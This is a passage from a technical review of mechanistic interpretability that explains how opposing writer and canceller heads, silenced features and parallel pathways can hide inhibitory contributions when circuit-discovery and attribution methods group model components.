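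The study used three models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and two made-up tasks. Each prompt lists four pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B, and ends with a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" task, the hidden rule is one of four: whether the first number exceeds 3, whether the second does, whether their sum exceeds 7, or whether they are equal. For example, if (3, 5) and (4, 5) are labeled A, and (1, 2) and (2, 3) are labeled B, the model should label (6, 3) A because its sum exceeds 7. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The readout is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats.

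Wang assigned roles to heads in two stages. In the first, Wang used direct logit attribution on 192 prompts to shortlist 20 to 30 heads for each combination of model and task. The shortlist contained the heads with the largest positive and negative contributions, and heads whose contribution changed when Wang shuffled the labels in the examples.

The next stage used 200 pairs of prompts that ended with the same query but demonstrated different rules. Let s be the change in the readout from the original prompt to the altered one. Wang ran the model on the altered prompt, restored one head's direct contribution to its value on the original prompt, and measured how far the readout moved back (e). The head's score was the average of e/s over pairs with s above 0.5 nats. Among heads that passed a significance test, Wang called those scoring at least +0.05 writers and those scoring −0.05 or lower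 cancellers. Pythia-410M had eight writers and six cancellers on the hierarchical task. The strongest writer scored +0.31 and the strongest canceller −0.22.

With these lists fixed, Wang set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table shows the resulting change in the readout. The last two columns give the cancelled share, with the joint effect as the net and the sum of the absolute values of the two separate effects as the gross. The final column uses the runs in which Wang replaced the outputs with their averages instead of zero.

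| Model and task | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Cancelled share | Cancelled share (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1B, hierarchical | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
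| 1.4B, modular | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Near-complete cancellation occurs in only one of the six cases, and the exact zero there is partly luck. Removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.17 nats when Wang replaced their outputs with averages instead of zeros, and by 0.05 to 0.07 nats in five further random selections of 500 prompts with outputs set to zero as before. The opposition itself is much more robust, since removing writers lowered the readout and removing cancellers raised it for every model, task, selection of prompts and type of ablation.

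Setting the cancellers to zero also increased accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. These gains are harder to interpret than the changes in the readout because the models could barely do the tasks, with original accuracies between 54.6 and 60.8 per cent when chance is 50. A model this close to chance can improve merely because it favours one of the two labels less. Accuracy was also less consistent under the other type of ablation. Replacing the cancellers with their averages changed it by −0.2 to +7.4 points, and replacing the writers with their averages increased it in all three models on the modular task, even though the readout fell.

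Wang then tested whether the heads keep their roles on other tasks. In all three models, groups identified on one rule task had the same opposing effects on the other rule task. For Pythia-410M, Wang also tried two vocabulary tasks, antonyms and the capitals of countries, this time measuring the logit of the right answer. Removing the hierarchical task's cancellers lowered the right antonym's logit by 1.56, so a group that hinders the model on one task strongly helps it on another. On capitals, removing the two canceller groups raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 and 0.23, so both still opposed it.

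The modular task's three cancellers had almost no effect on antonyms (+0.03). All three also belong to the hierarchical task's group of six, so that group's large effect on antonyms must depend on the other three heads, alone or in combination with the first three. All six heads are cancellers on the hierarchical task, but this is weak evidence of what any of them will do on other tasks.

The antonym result needs some caution because the measure changed along with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves a model's output unchanged. Part of the fall of 1.56 could be an equal fall in every logit, which would not make the right antonym less likely. Wang's study is also limited to small models and two artificial tasks with the same format. It selected the heads with a custom screening procedure,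 so they may differ slightly from those the standard method for building function vectors would choose.

### What a small joint effect leaves open

Removing all 14 heads from Pythia-410M produces an average change of 0.00, as removing an idle group would, so this test alone could lead a researcher to conclude that the heads play no part in the hierarchical task. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to remove only part of the group. Removing just the writers or just the cancellers moves the readout by a quarter of a nat or more, while removing part of an idle group does nothing.

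Even removing both groups together had an effect, raising accuracy from 54.6 to 57.6 per cent, or 15 more correct answers out of 500. The change in the readout is averaged over prompts, so rises on some prompts can offset falls on others. On the modular task, removing both groups from the same model lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points.

Steering the whole group may not reveal the balance either. If the direct contributions add up to zero, doubling them all or reversing all their signs still gives zero. But anything that affects the two sides unequally can upset the balance. For example, a prompt might activate only the cancellers, or further training might weaken the writers.

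Some researchers try to avoid this problem by ranking components by the absolute size of their effects, which keeps strong negative ones near the top. This ranking identifies the large contributors but discards the sign of each effect. In the five-feature example, the top two features contribute +3 and −3, so a group made from them would have a net contribution of zero.

Wang ranked the real heads this way, taking the 20 with the largest absolute effects for each model and task. On the hierarchical task, the three lists together contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. A researcher who labelled the hierarchical lists "heads that apply the rule" would have been wrong about nine of the ten listed heads whose role is known. Keeping only the positive contributors would avoid that mistake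 but leave the negative heads out of the explanation. The simplest remedy is to record the sign of each effect along with its size and check both before merging contributors.

### Noise, calibration or error

Members that oppose each other might be noise left over from training, or they might be mistakes. Or they might moderate other components and so keep the model from being too confident, which researchers call calibration. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who plans to remove them.

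Wang fixed the membership of the groups beforehand, and their signs still repeated on new prompts, which should not happen if the opposition were noise. In another experiment, Wang kept the attention pattern of the strongest canceller for each model and task but shuffled the information it read from different positions. This removed between 52 and 83 per cent of its negative contribution, so most of the opposition depends on what the prompt contains.

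Comparing the selected heads with random ones is another useful check. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in Google's Gemma 3-12B that help to lower the original answer's score when a question is negated. Replacing these heads' outputs with the ones they would have had without the negation shifted the normalised gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for random sets of five heads. In a smaller Gemma model the figures were 29.5 and 12.0 per cent, so without the comparison a researcher would have overestimated the importance of the selected heads.

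The negation heads also show that a task can require lowering a token's logit. The original answer is wrong once the question is negated, so these heads help the model by inhibiting that answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a similar head in Pythia-160M for the task with Mary and John. It lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", and disabling it in the finished model reduces the advantage of "Mary" by 2.66 logits. This head would be an inhibitory member of a group labelled "say John", but one of the strongest positive contributors in a group labelled "say Mary rather than John". Whether two members oppose each other therefore depends on which quantity the researcher chooses.

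A component that calibrates the model by moderating its confidence should have a different effect. It should slightly increase the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) when the model is right, and greatly reduce it when the model is confidently wrong. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small by preventing its activation from rising above its average and recording the change in the loss. On passages that repeat earlier text, where the model is usually very confident, limiting the neuron reduced the model's uncertainty (measured as entropy) by up to 70 per cent.

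This neuron would barely show up in a calculation of net and gross contributions. It adds a large vector in directions that hardly affect any logit directly. This increases the size of the final sum, so the rescaling step shrinks all the logits together. Direct logit attribution treats the divisor ρ as fixed and therefore leaves out this effect. As a result, a cancelled share based on direct contributions covers only the opposition that acts on particular tokens.

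The evidence that head 10.7 helps calibrate the model's confidence is fairly good. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more confident and that head 10.7 makes it less so. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They warn that calibration may be a side effect, and that a head's main use in the finished model may differ from the reason it formed. Negative heads might instead develop, they suggest, to restrain crude copying by earlier heads, or to offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them.

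A component that moderates another should respond to it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing for this with path patching, which alters only the link between two chosen components. Head 10.7 clearly responds to the name movers, since its contribution to the right answer changed from negative to positive when Wang and colleagues disabled all three of them. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), however, the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and cannot receive its output. It therefore cannot be correcting a mistake it has detected, though it still seems to adjust the copying head's effect slightly.

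Wang's ablation results allow a similar test of the cancellers. If the cancellers opposed the right answer only in response to the writers, removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone. For Pythia-410M on the hierarchical task, removing the writers lowered the readout by 0.25 nats, while removing both groups left it unchanged. The cancellers therefore lowered the readout by about 0.25 nats without the writers, compared with 0.29 when the writers were present. When the removed outputs were replaced with averages instead of zeros, the cancellers' effect fell from 0.29 to 0.17, which suggests that part of it depends on the writers. Most of the opposition is not a reaction to these writers, although it could be a reaction to something else.

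To show that a component is an error, a researcher needs to find that removing it improves the model's performance in some cases and does little harm in others. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) comes close to this. It tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on prompts with many wrongly labelled examples, and identified five late attention heads that copy the wrong labels. Zeroing these heads closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with right ones, and reduced accuracy only slightly on the latter. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. However, the five heads count as errors only if the aim is to give true answers. GPT-J was trained to continue text, and a text that begins with a pattern of wrong labels would probably continue it.

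An improvement in accuracy after heads are removed is, by itself, only weak evidence that those heads were working against the model. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads in code-writing models by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each head adds to or takes away from a result. Zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking, even those with the most positive scores, improved accuracy on some tasks, adding as many as 271 correct predictions in a model with 15 billion parameters. Zeroing more heads made performance collapse.

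A model's training history can show whether inhibitory heads developed to correct a problem. Dahiya and Blondin followed the Pythia models through training and found an early period in which the models preferred the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7 per cent, even as the model improved at predicting text in general. At that stage, heads that copy the repeated name were already pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and the head that later suppresses the name gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second occurrence. A thousand training steps later, that head gave it 85 per cent, and the model's accuracy was recovering.

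Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. In the three model sizes they studied most closely, this closed between 35 and 68 per cent of the gap in logit difference between the early model and the finished one. The result fits the idea that suppression develops to restrain crude copying, at least on this task. They have not established why copying comes first.

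On this evidence, Wang's cancellers are not noise, but it is unclear whether they are errors or useful components that happen to hinder the model on two artificial tasks. The antonym result favours the second view, as does McDougall and colleagues' finding that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small directly harm the prediction on more than a quarter of tokens. They also mention two heads that harm it on most tokens but still help on average. Measuring how removing the cancellers changes the loss on ordinary text would help settle the question. Because a component that hinders the model on one prompt may help on others, an inhibitory member of an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt, is not a sign that anything has gone wrong in the model.

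## Inhibitory contributors that are dropped before grouping

Before grouping, researchers cut thousands of components and connections down to a shortlist, and several common ways of doing this leave out inhibitory contributors. Checking the signs of a group's members can't reveal opposition from contributors that were left out. The members of a group built from such a shortlist all seem to push the output in the same direction, and the group's cancelled share may be close to zero even though other parts of the model strongly oppose the group's effect.

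### How the choice of score removes negative components

Researchers call the part of a network that carries out a task a circuit. Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the Mary and John task by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value passed along the edge with the value from an altered prompt, such as one with three unrelated names. If this worsens a chosen score by less than a threshold, τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

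Suppose the score is the logit difference, L, between the right name and the wrong one. ACDC then deletes an edge whenever

L(with the edge) − L(without it) < τ

Deleting an edge that works against the correct name raises L, so the left side is negative. Since the threshold τ is positive, ACDC deletes the edge however low τ is. With this score, Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC recovered the negative name movers, the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit.

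They had more success with KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the full model's. If the full model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the circuit gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so deleting an inhibitory connection now counts as a loss of accuracy. ACDC's choice of edges also agreed better with the hand-found circuit when it used KL divergence. It scored 0.869, compared with 0.589 when it used the logit difference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

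The negative name movers were hard to find. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC recovered nine heads, all from the circuit found by hand, but missed both negative name movers. At about 0.004, it recovered both, but the graph had 443 of 32,923 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not included in their circuit.

Part of the reason may be that KL divergence penalises the loss of positive and negative components unequally. Suppose only two names are possible and the model prefers the right one by 2 logits, giving it a probability of 0.88. Deleting a component that contributes +1 lowers the logit difference to 1 and produces a divergence of 0.067, while deleting one that contributes −1 raises the difference to 3 and produces a divergence of 0.041. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would keep the positive component and delete the negative one, although they are equally large. This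 asymmetry arises whenever the model already favours the right answer, because raising the logit difference then changes the probabilities less than lowering it by the same amount.

KL divergence has other drawbacks. It covers every possible next token, so a component can survive because it affects some word unrelated to the choice between the names. This could account for some of the extra heads. The divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a surviving component helps or hinders the right answer. The researcher has to measure that separately before forming groups.

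### Circuits that outperform the model

A circuit without its negative parts can appear to recover more than all of the model's performance. Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as a fraction, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the logit difference is 2 for N and 0 for ∅, and the search omits a component that contributes −1, then the logit difference for C is 3. This makes f equal to 1.5, which a reader could mistake for a sign of an unusually good explanation.

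Without its negative name movers, Wang and colleagues' circuit exceeded the full model's logit difference by about 0.5. Automated searches can overshoot by much more. When Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits that maximise the logit difference, some small circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

Searching for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference, instead of maximising it, is an obvious fix, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during the search. Whenever the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, deleting a helpful component brings the two closer, and the algorithm discards components that it would have kept at another point in the search. So the result depends on the order in which the algorithm examines the edges.

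Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness (f) for two purposes, and they give each its own measure. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages f over circuits of many sizes. Higher is better, so CPR suits a search for components that promote a behaviour. The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages |1 − f|, and zero is best, which suits a search for the whole mechanism, including the parts that work against the behaviour.

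The two measures favour different circuits in the results of a 2025 competition based on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a method with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same model and task, Gemma-2-2B completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. A single series of circuits could not produce both scores, because if f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20. The method must have used one selection of edges for CPR and another for CMD.

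One entry to the competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), describes two such selections. For CPR, it keeps edges whose scores stay positive when recalculated on different samples of the data, and it reaches a CPR score of 5.44 in one case. For CMD, it fills a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and chooses the rest by absolute score. Groups made from the CPR circuit would have few or no inhibitory members because the selection excludes them. The label "components that promote the right name" would be fair for such a group, but "components that decide between the names" would not.

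Even CMD can give a better score to a search that leaves out negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method which correctly gives these components high absolute scores will include them in its small circuits, where they lower f and so increase its distance from 1. Suppose four components contribute +2, +2, +1 and −3, so that the model's logit difference is 2, and a method adds them to the circuit one at a time. If it ranks them by absolute size, the −3 comes first, the circuits have logit differences of −3, −1, 1 and 2, and the average distance is 1.125. If it leaves the −3 until last, the logit differences are 2, 4, 5 and 2, and the average distance is 0.625, which is a better score even though the largest contributor is ranked last. Researchers still use CMD, for example in *Language Model Circuits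 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

### Scores that cancel across token positions

Methods can also lose inhibitory effects before they rank the components. An attention head or connection operates at every token of a prompt, so it has a separate effect at each position. Many automated methods add these effects together and rank components by the totals. If a connection's effect at one position raises the right answer's logit and its effect at another lowers it, the total may be close to zero, and the method then discards the connection.

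Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how the output would change if an edge carried its value from an altered prompt. Let g(e, x, t) be the score of edge e on example x at position t. They compared two ways of combining the scores:

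- Rule A: Σₓ Σₜ |g(e, x, t)|
- Rule B: Σₓ |Σₜ g(e, x, t)|

Rule A takes absolute values before adding, so positive and negative scores can't cancel. Rule B first adds the signed scores within each example. An edge with scores of +5 and −4 at two positions in the same example gets 9 under rule A but 1 under rule B, where it ranks below an edge with a single score of +2.

Of the top 1 per cent of edges under one rule, 17.1 per cent were missing from the top 1 per cent under the other. As a control, Haklay and colleagues applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, and the lists differed by only 3.9 per cent. For the top 10 per cent of edges, the lists differed by 12.1 per cent between rules and 2.3 per cent between subsets.

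The comparison covers only cancellation between positions, because both rules add absolute values across examples. A method that also adds signed scores across examples could lose more edges. But some of the difference may come from edges with small scores of random sign at many positions, which add up under rule A and largely cancel under rule B. The 17.1 per cent is therefore not a count of important edges that rule B wrongly dropped.

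Even without cancellation, adding up scores across positions can favour the wrong edges, because an edge with a small effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared rule A with a ranking based on each edge's largest absolute score, the top 1 per cent of edges again differed by about a sixth (17.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for the control).

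Their remedy is to score each edge separately at each position and decide whether it belongs in the circuit there, including the edges that carry information from earlier positions to an attention head at a later one. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, the position-specific circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

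This is straightforward if every prompt has the same length and structure. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The score of an edge for a span is

g(span) = average over examples of Σ g(e, x, t) for positions t in the span

The scores in this sum keep their signs, so effects at two tokens of the same span can still cancel, as can effects on two different examples. The method prevents cancellation between spans, so it helps more when the spans separate the positions where an edge has opposite effects.

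### Features that other features have silenced

Attribution graphs partly avoid both problems. Each node belongs to a particular position, and the pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes and edges using absolute edge weights, so an active feature with strong negative edges can remain after pruning. They mention that influence could instead be calculated with negative weights set to zero, which would lose these inhibitory effects.

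Inactive features, however, are missing from the graph. Suppose a feature becomes active only if its total input is above zero. If some features send it +4 and others send it −5, its total input is −1 and it stays inactive. The graph then leaves out both the feature and the edges into it. The features that supplied the −5 may still appear because of their other effects, but the graph won't show that they kept this feature inactive.

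Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are suppressed by features for well-known people or for questions with known answers. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph for that prompt leaves them out. A supernode of features for a famous person would then seem only to promote facts about the person, when it also helps stop the model from declining to answer.

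To find the missing features, the researchers compared prompts about people the model can answer questions about, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about people it can't, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". They then studied the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Researchers can add a silent feature found this way to the graph. But they must already suspect what is missing to choose a suitable second prompt, whereas attribution graphs are useful partly because they allow exploration without a hypothesis.

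Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would remove active features one at a time and record which silent ones become active. This would find the feature above if a single suppressor supplied the −5. If two suppressors each supplied −5, removing either would still leave a total of −1, so the search would also have to remove active features in pairs.

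### Why weighting by joint activity misses inhibition

It may seem that silent features would be easier to find by studying many prompts at once. Two features have a fixed weight between them, V, based on how the later feature responds to what the earlier one adds to the residual stream. But with millions of features, many pairs have large weights by accident and are never active together, so these weights play no part in the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To filter it out, they multiply the weight from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active together:

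weighted value = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations and E is the average over many tokens. The trouble is that if feature i always silences feature j, the product aᵢaⱼ is always zero, and so is the weighted value.

Suppose other inputs would give j an activation of 3 on each of four tokens, and i has an activation of 1 on two of them. The table shows what happens as the inhibition gets stronger.

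| V | Activation of j when i is active | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −0.40 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.50 |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.36 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 0 | 0 |

Partial inhibition still gets a negative value, but complete inhibition looks the same as no connection. Groups based on these values would therefore omit the most effective suppressors.

Ameisen and colleagues' data show how hard the problem is to avoid. They examined the connections of 1,000 features in their 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights were much rarer among pairs of features that were ever active together than among all pairs. The large negative weights may reflect inhibition so effective that the two features are never active together, or they may be interference. Many of the largest positive weights also connected features that were never active together, and inhibition cannot explain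 those. Removing the source feature of a negative weight on prompts where it is active, and checking whether the target feature switches on, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Two 2026 papers look for suppression directly. *DifFRACT*, which applies attribution graphs to an image-generating model, identifies suppressor features whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. Switching the image from one concept to the other requires changing both the features that are present and the ones that suppress the alternative. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta) scores features in language models, including silent ones, by how strongly the input drives them and how strongly active features suppress them. Complete suppression reduces a joint-activity score to zero, but not this score, because neither of its measurements requires the feature itself to be active.

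## Members that affect the output through different routes

Two features can raise the same logit by the same amount through different later components, as in the earlier example with P and Q. One feature can also add to the logit directly while the other raises it by activating a third feature.

### Direct and indirect effects

Removing a component shows its total effect through all routes combined. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes isolating a component's direct effect on a later one by changing only the value passed from the first to the second, so that any component in between still receives the original value.

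Suppose a group has two features, each with an activation of 1. The direct feature adds 2 to the logit of the answer. The indirect feature adds 4 to the input of a later feature, M, which has no other input. Like other features, M can't have an activation below zero. M adds half its activation to the logit, so the indirect feature's total effect is also 2.

| What the researcher does | Change in logit (direct feature) | Change in logit (indirect feature) |
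|---|---|---|
| Removes the feature | −2 | −2 |
| Removes it while holding M at 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Removes it on a prompt where another feature sends M −3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Reverses its sign | −4 | −2 |

Ordinary ablation gives the same result for both features, but ablating them while holding M fixed gives different results. Their effects also differ on a prompt where something else inhibits M. Reversing their signs distinguishes them too, because M's activation can't go below zero, and once it reaches zero the indirect feature has no further effect.

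Real models often use both kinds of route for the same answer. In the review by Lindsey and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" partly by activating "Texas" features, which lead to "say Austin" features. The graph also contains shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. If a researcher suppressed the "Texas" features, the model might still answer "Austin" through the shortcut, which would make the intermediate step look unnecessary. A supernode labelled "Dallas" could contain some features that mainly use the shortcut and others that mainly use the "Texas" step.

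### The Michael Jordan supernode

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completes with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. Their diagram has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other runs from a supernode for Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The supernode also has a direct edge to the "basketball" logit, through attention heads alone.

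The members of this loose supernode, which also includes features for other celebrities and unrelated concepts, probably affect the output in different ways. The first-layer feature for the full name already identifies the player. A feature for "Michael" alone would presumably be just as active in a sentence about Michael Jackson, so it can lead to basketball only in combination with something else.

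Removing either the "sport" supernode or the Michael Jordan supernode had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other supernode. This is good evidence that the two paths run in parallel. It doesn't show which routes the members of the Michael Jordan supernode take, because the experiment changed them all together. Some may feed the basketball features, some may use the direct edge, and some may do very little. Ameisen and colleagues think a complex set of mechanisms supplies the information about Jordan, which the diagram reduces to one box.

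### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" and found three main pathways. One computes the final digit of the sum, and the other two estimate its size, one with low precision and the other with moderate precision. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could record exactly which of these problems activate each feature.

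The pathways begin with features for the two inputs, such as "ends in 6" or "about 30". These activate what the researchers call lookup table features, each of which responds to certain combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup table features then activate features for the sum.

The middle step is necessary because a feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. A feature that detected a sum of 5 in one step would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. But the inputs for those two problems have the same combined total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, even though neither equals 5.

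Features from all three pathways raise the logit of 95, so a researcher could put them in one group labelled "say 95". This would hide differences in what the features do. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and another adds 3 to every number from 90 to 99. Only 95 gets both, for a total of 6. Removing either feature lowers the logit of 95 by 3, but causes different mistakes. Without the first, the model can't distinguish 95 from the other numbers in the nineties, and without the second, it can't distinguish 95 from 5, 15, 25 and so on.

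When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features in the real model, the final-digit pathway collapsed but the size estimates stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the final digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6+6 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against taking this numerology too seriously. Suppressing the approximate values of the inputs disrupted the size estimate but left the final digit intact. The evidence for separate pathways is strong, but the explanation of what a damaged pathway computes is a guess that failed in one of two cases.

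Ameisen and colleagues think it likely that, in less clear-cut examples, labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" conflate features at different depths with specialised roles. Their experience with addition supports this, because when they labelled features only from the texts that activate them, they took a lookup table feature for 6 and 9 to be one that represents a sum ending in 5. Both features belong to the same pathway, but the first is an intermediate step and the second is its result. They found the mistake by using the full table of arithmetic problems, but no such table exists for harmful requests.

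### Factual recall as a sum of mechanisms

A year before this work on attribution graphs, *Summing Up the Facts* described parallel routes among attention heads. The study used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly with Pythia-2.8B. It found that many heads are less selective than earlier research had suggested. In the earlier account, the model gathers information about the subject, and later heads extract only the fact needed to complete the prompt.

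Some attention heads, which the researchers called subject heads, attend to the subject and promote facts about it whether or not they answer the question. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one such head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads attend to words such as "country of" and promote many countries, without promoting the right one more than the others. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt do much the same. On a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy" gets the highest score because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, so the subject heads, relation heads and MLP layers all promote it.

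The researchers sorted the heads by splitting each one's direct contribution by source token. They counted a head as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. The rest were mixed heads, which draw a useful contribution from both. A mixed head affects the output through two routes, so this kind of difference can be hidden even within a single component.

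The study calls a computation additive only if its parts have clearly different effects across the possible outputs, so two identical components that raise the score of the same answer don't qualify. The study's example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias favours "false" by 1.5. Multiples of 6 finish at +0.5, while numbers that pass just one test finish at −0.5. Both circuits contribute equally whenever the answer is yes, but neither tests for divisibility by 6.

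Whether a researcher notices such differences depends on which quantity they measure. If a relation head raises the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" equally, it contributes nothing to the difference between them. The study makes the same criticism of work on the Mary and John task, where measuring the difference between the two names' logits leaves out whatever leads the model to predict a name.

The original evidence came from a small set of hand-written prompts, all with the right answer among the model's top ten predictions. Relation heads also seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models. But *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes factual recall as the combined effect of several additive mechanisms.

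In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested the idea more directly on facts that change over time. A model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid", but with "Juventus" if the year is 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the year affects the answer through two routes. The year can change the model's representation of Ronaldo, which the end of the prompt then draws on, or the end of the prompt can attend to the year directly.

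To measure each route, the researchers blocked attention to the year from every later token except those on that route. The score was the logit of the right answer minus that of an answer from another year. In three models, the sum of the gains from the two routes was within 5 per cent of the gain with both open, and in the fourth it was 7 per cent lower. Of the questions that at least one route helped with, 73 to 82 per cent were helped by each route on its own.

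The second route is direct only in that it bypasses the subject. Niwa and colleagues took the signal that the end of the prompt receives from the year and copied it into a run with a different year. This recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the difference between the two runs, but at most 1 per cent when they held the MLP outputs at the end of the prompt fixed. The signal therefore has almost no effect on the logits until the MLP layers transform it. The results cover English prompts of one form, in which the year always comes before the subject. If the year came after the subject, the first route couldn't exist.

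### Two populations behind in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers have attributed it to two kinds of attention head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that the same token will come next. Function-vector heads produce the function vectors described earlier.

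Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for each role and took the top 2 per cent by each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

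This correlation made the induction heads look more important than they were. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept every head that ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, removing induction heads lowered accuracy little more than removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

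Some earlier studies measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. A single group labelled "in-context learning heads" would therefore contain two sets of heads that matter for different outcomes.

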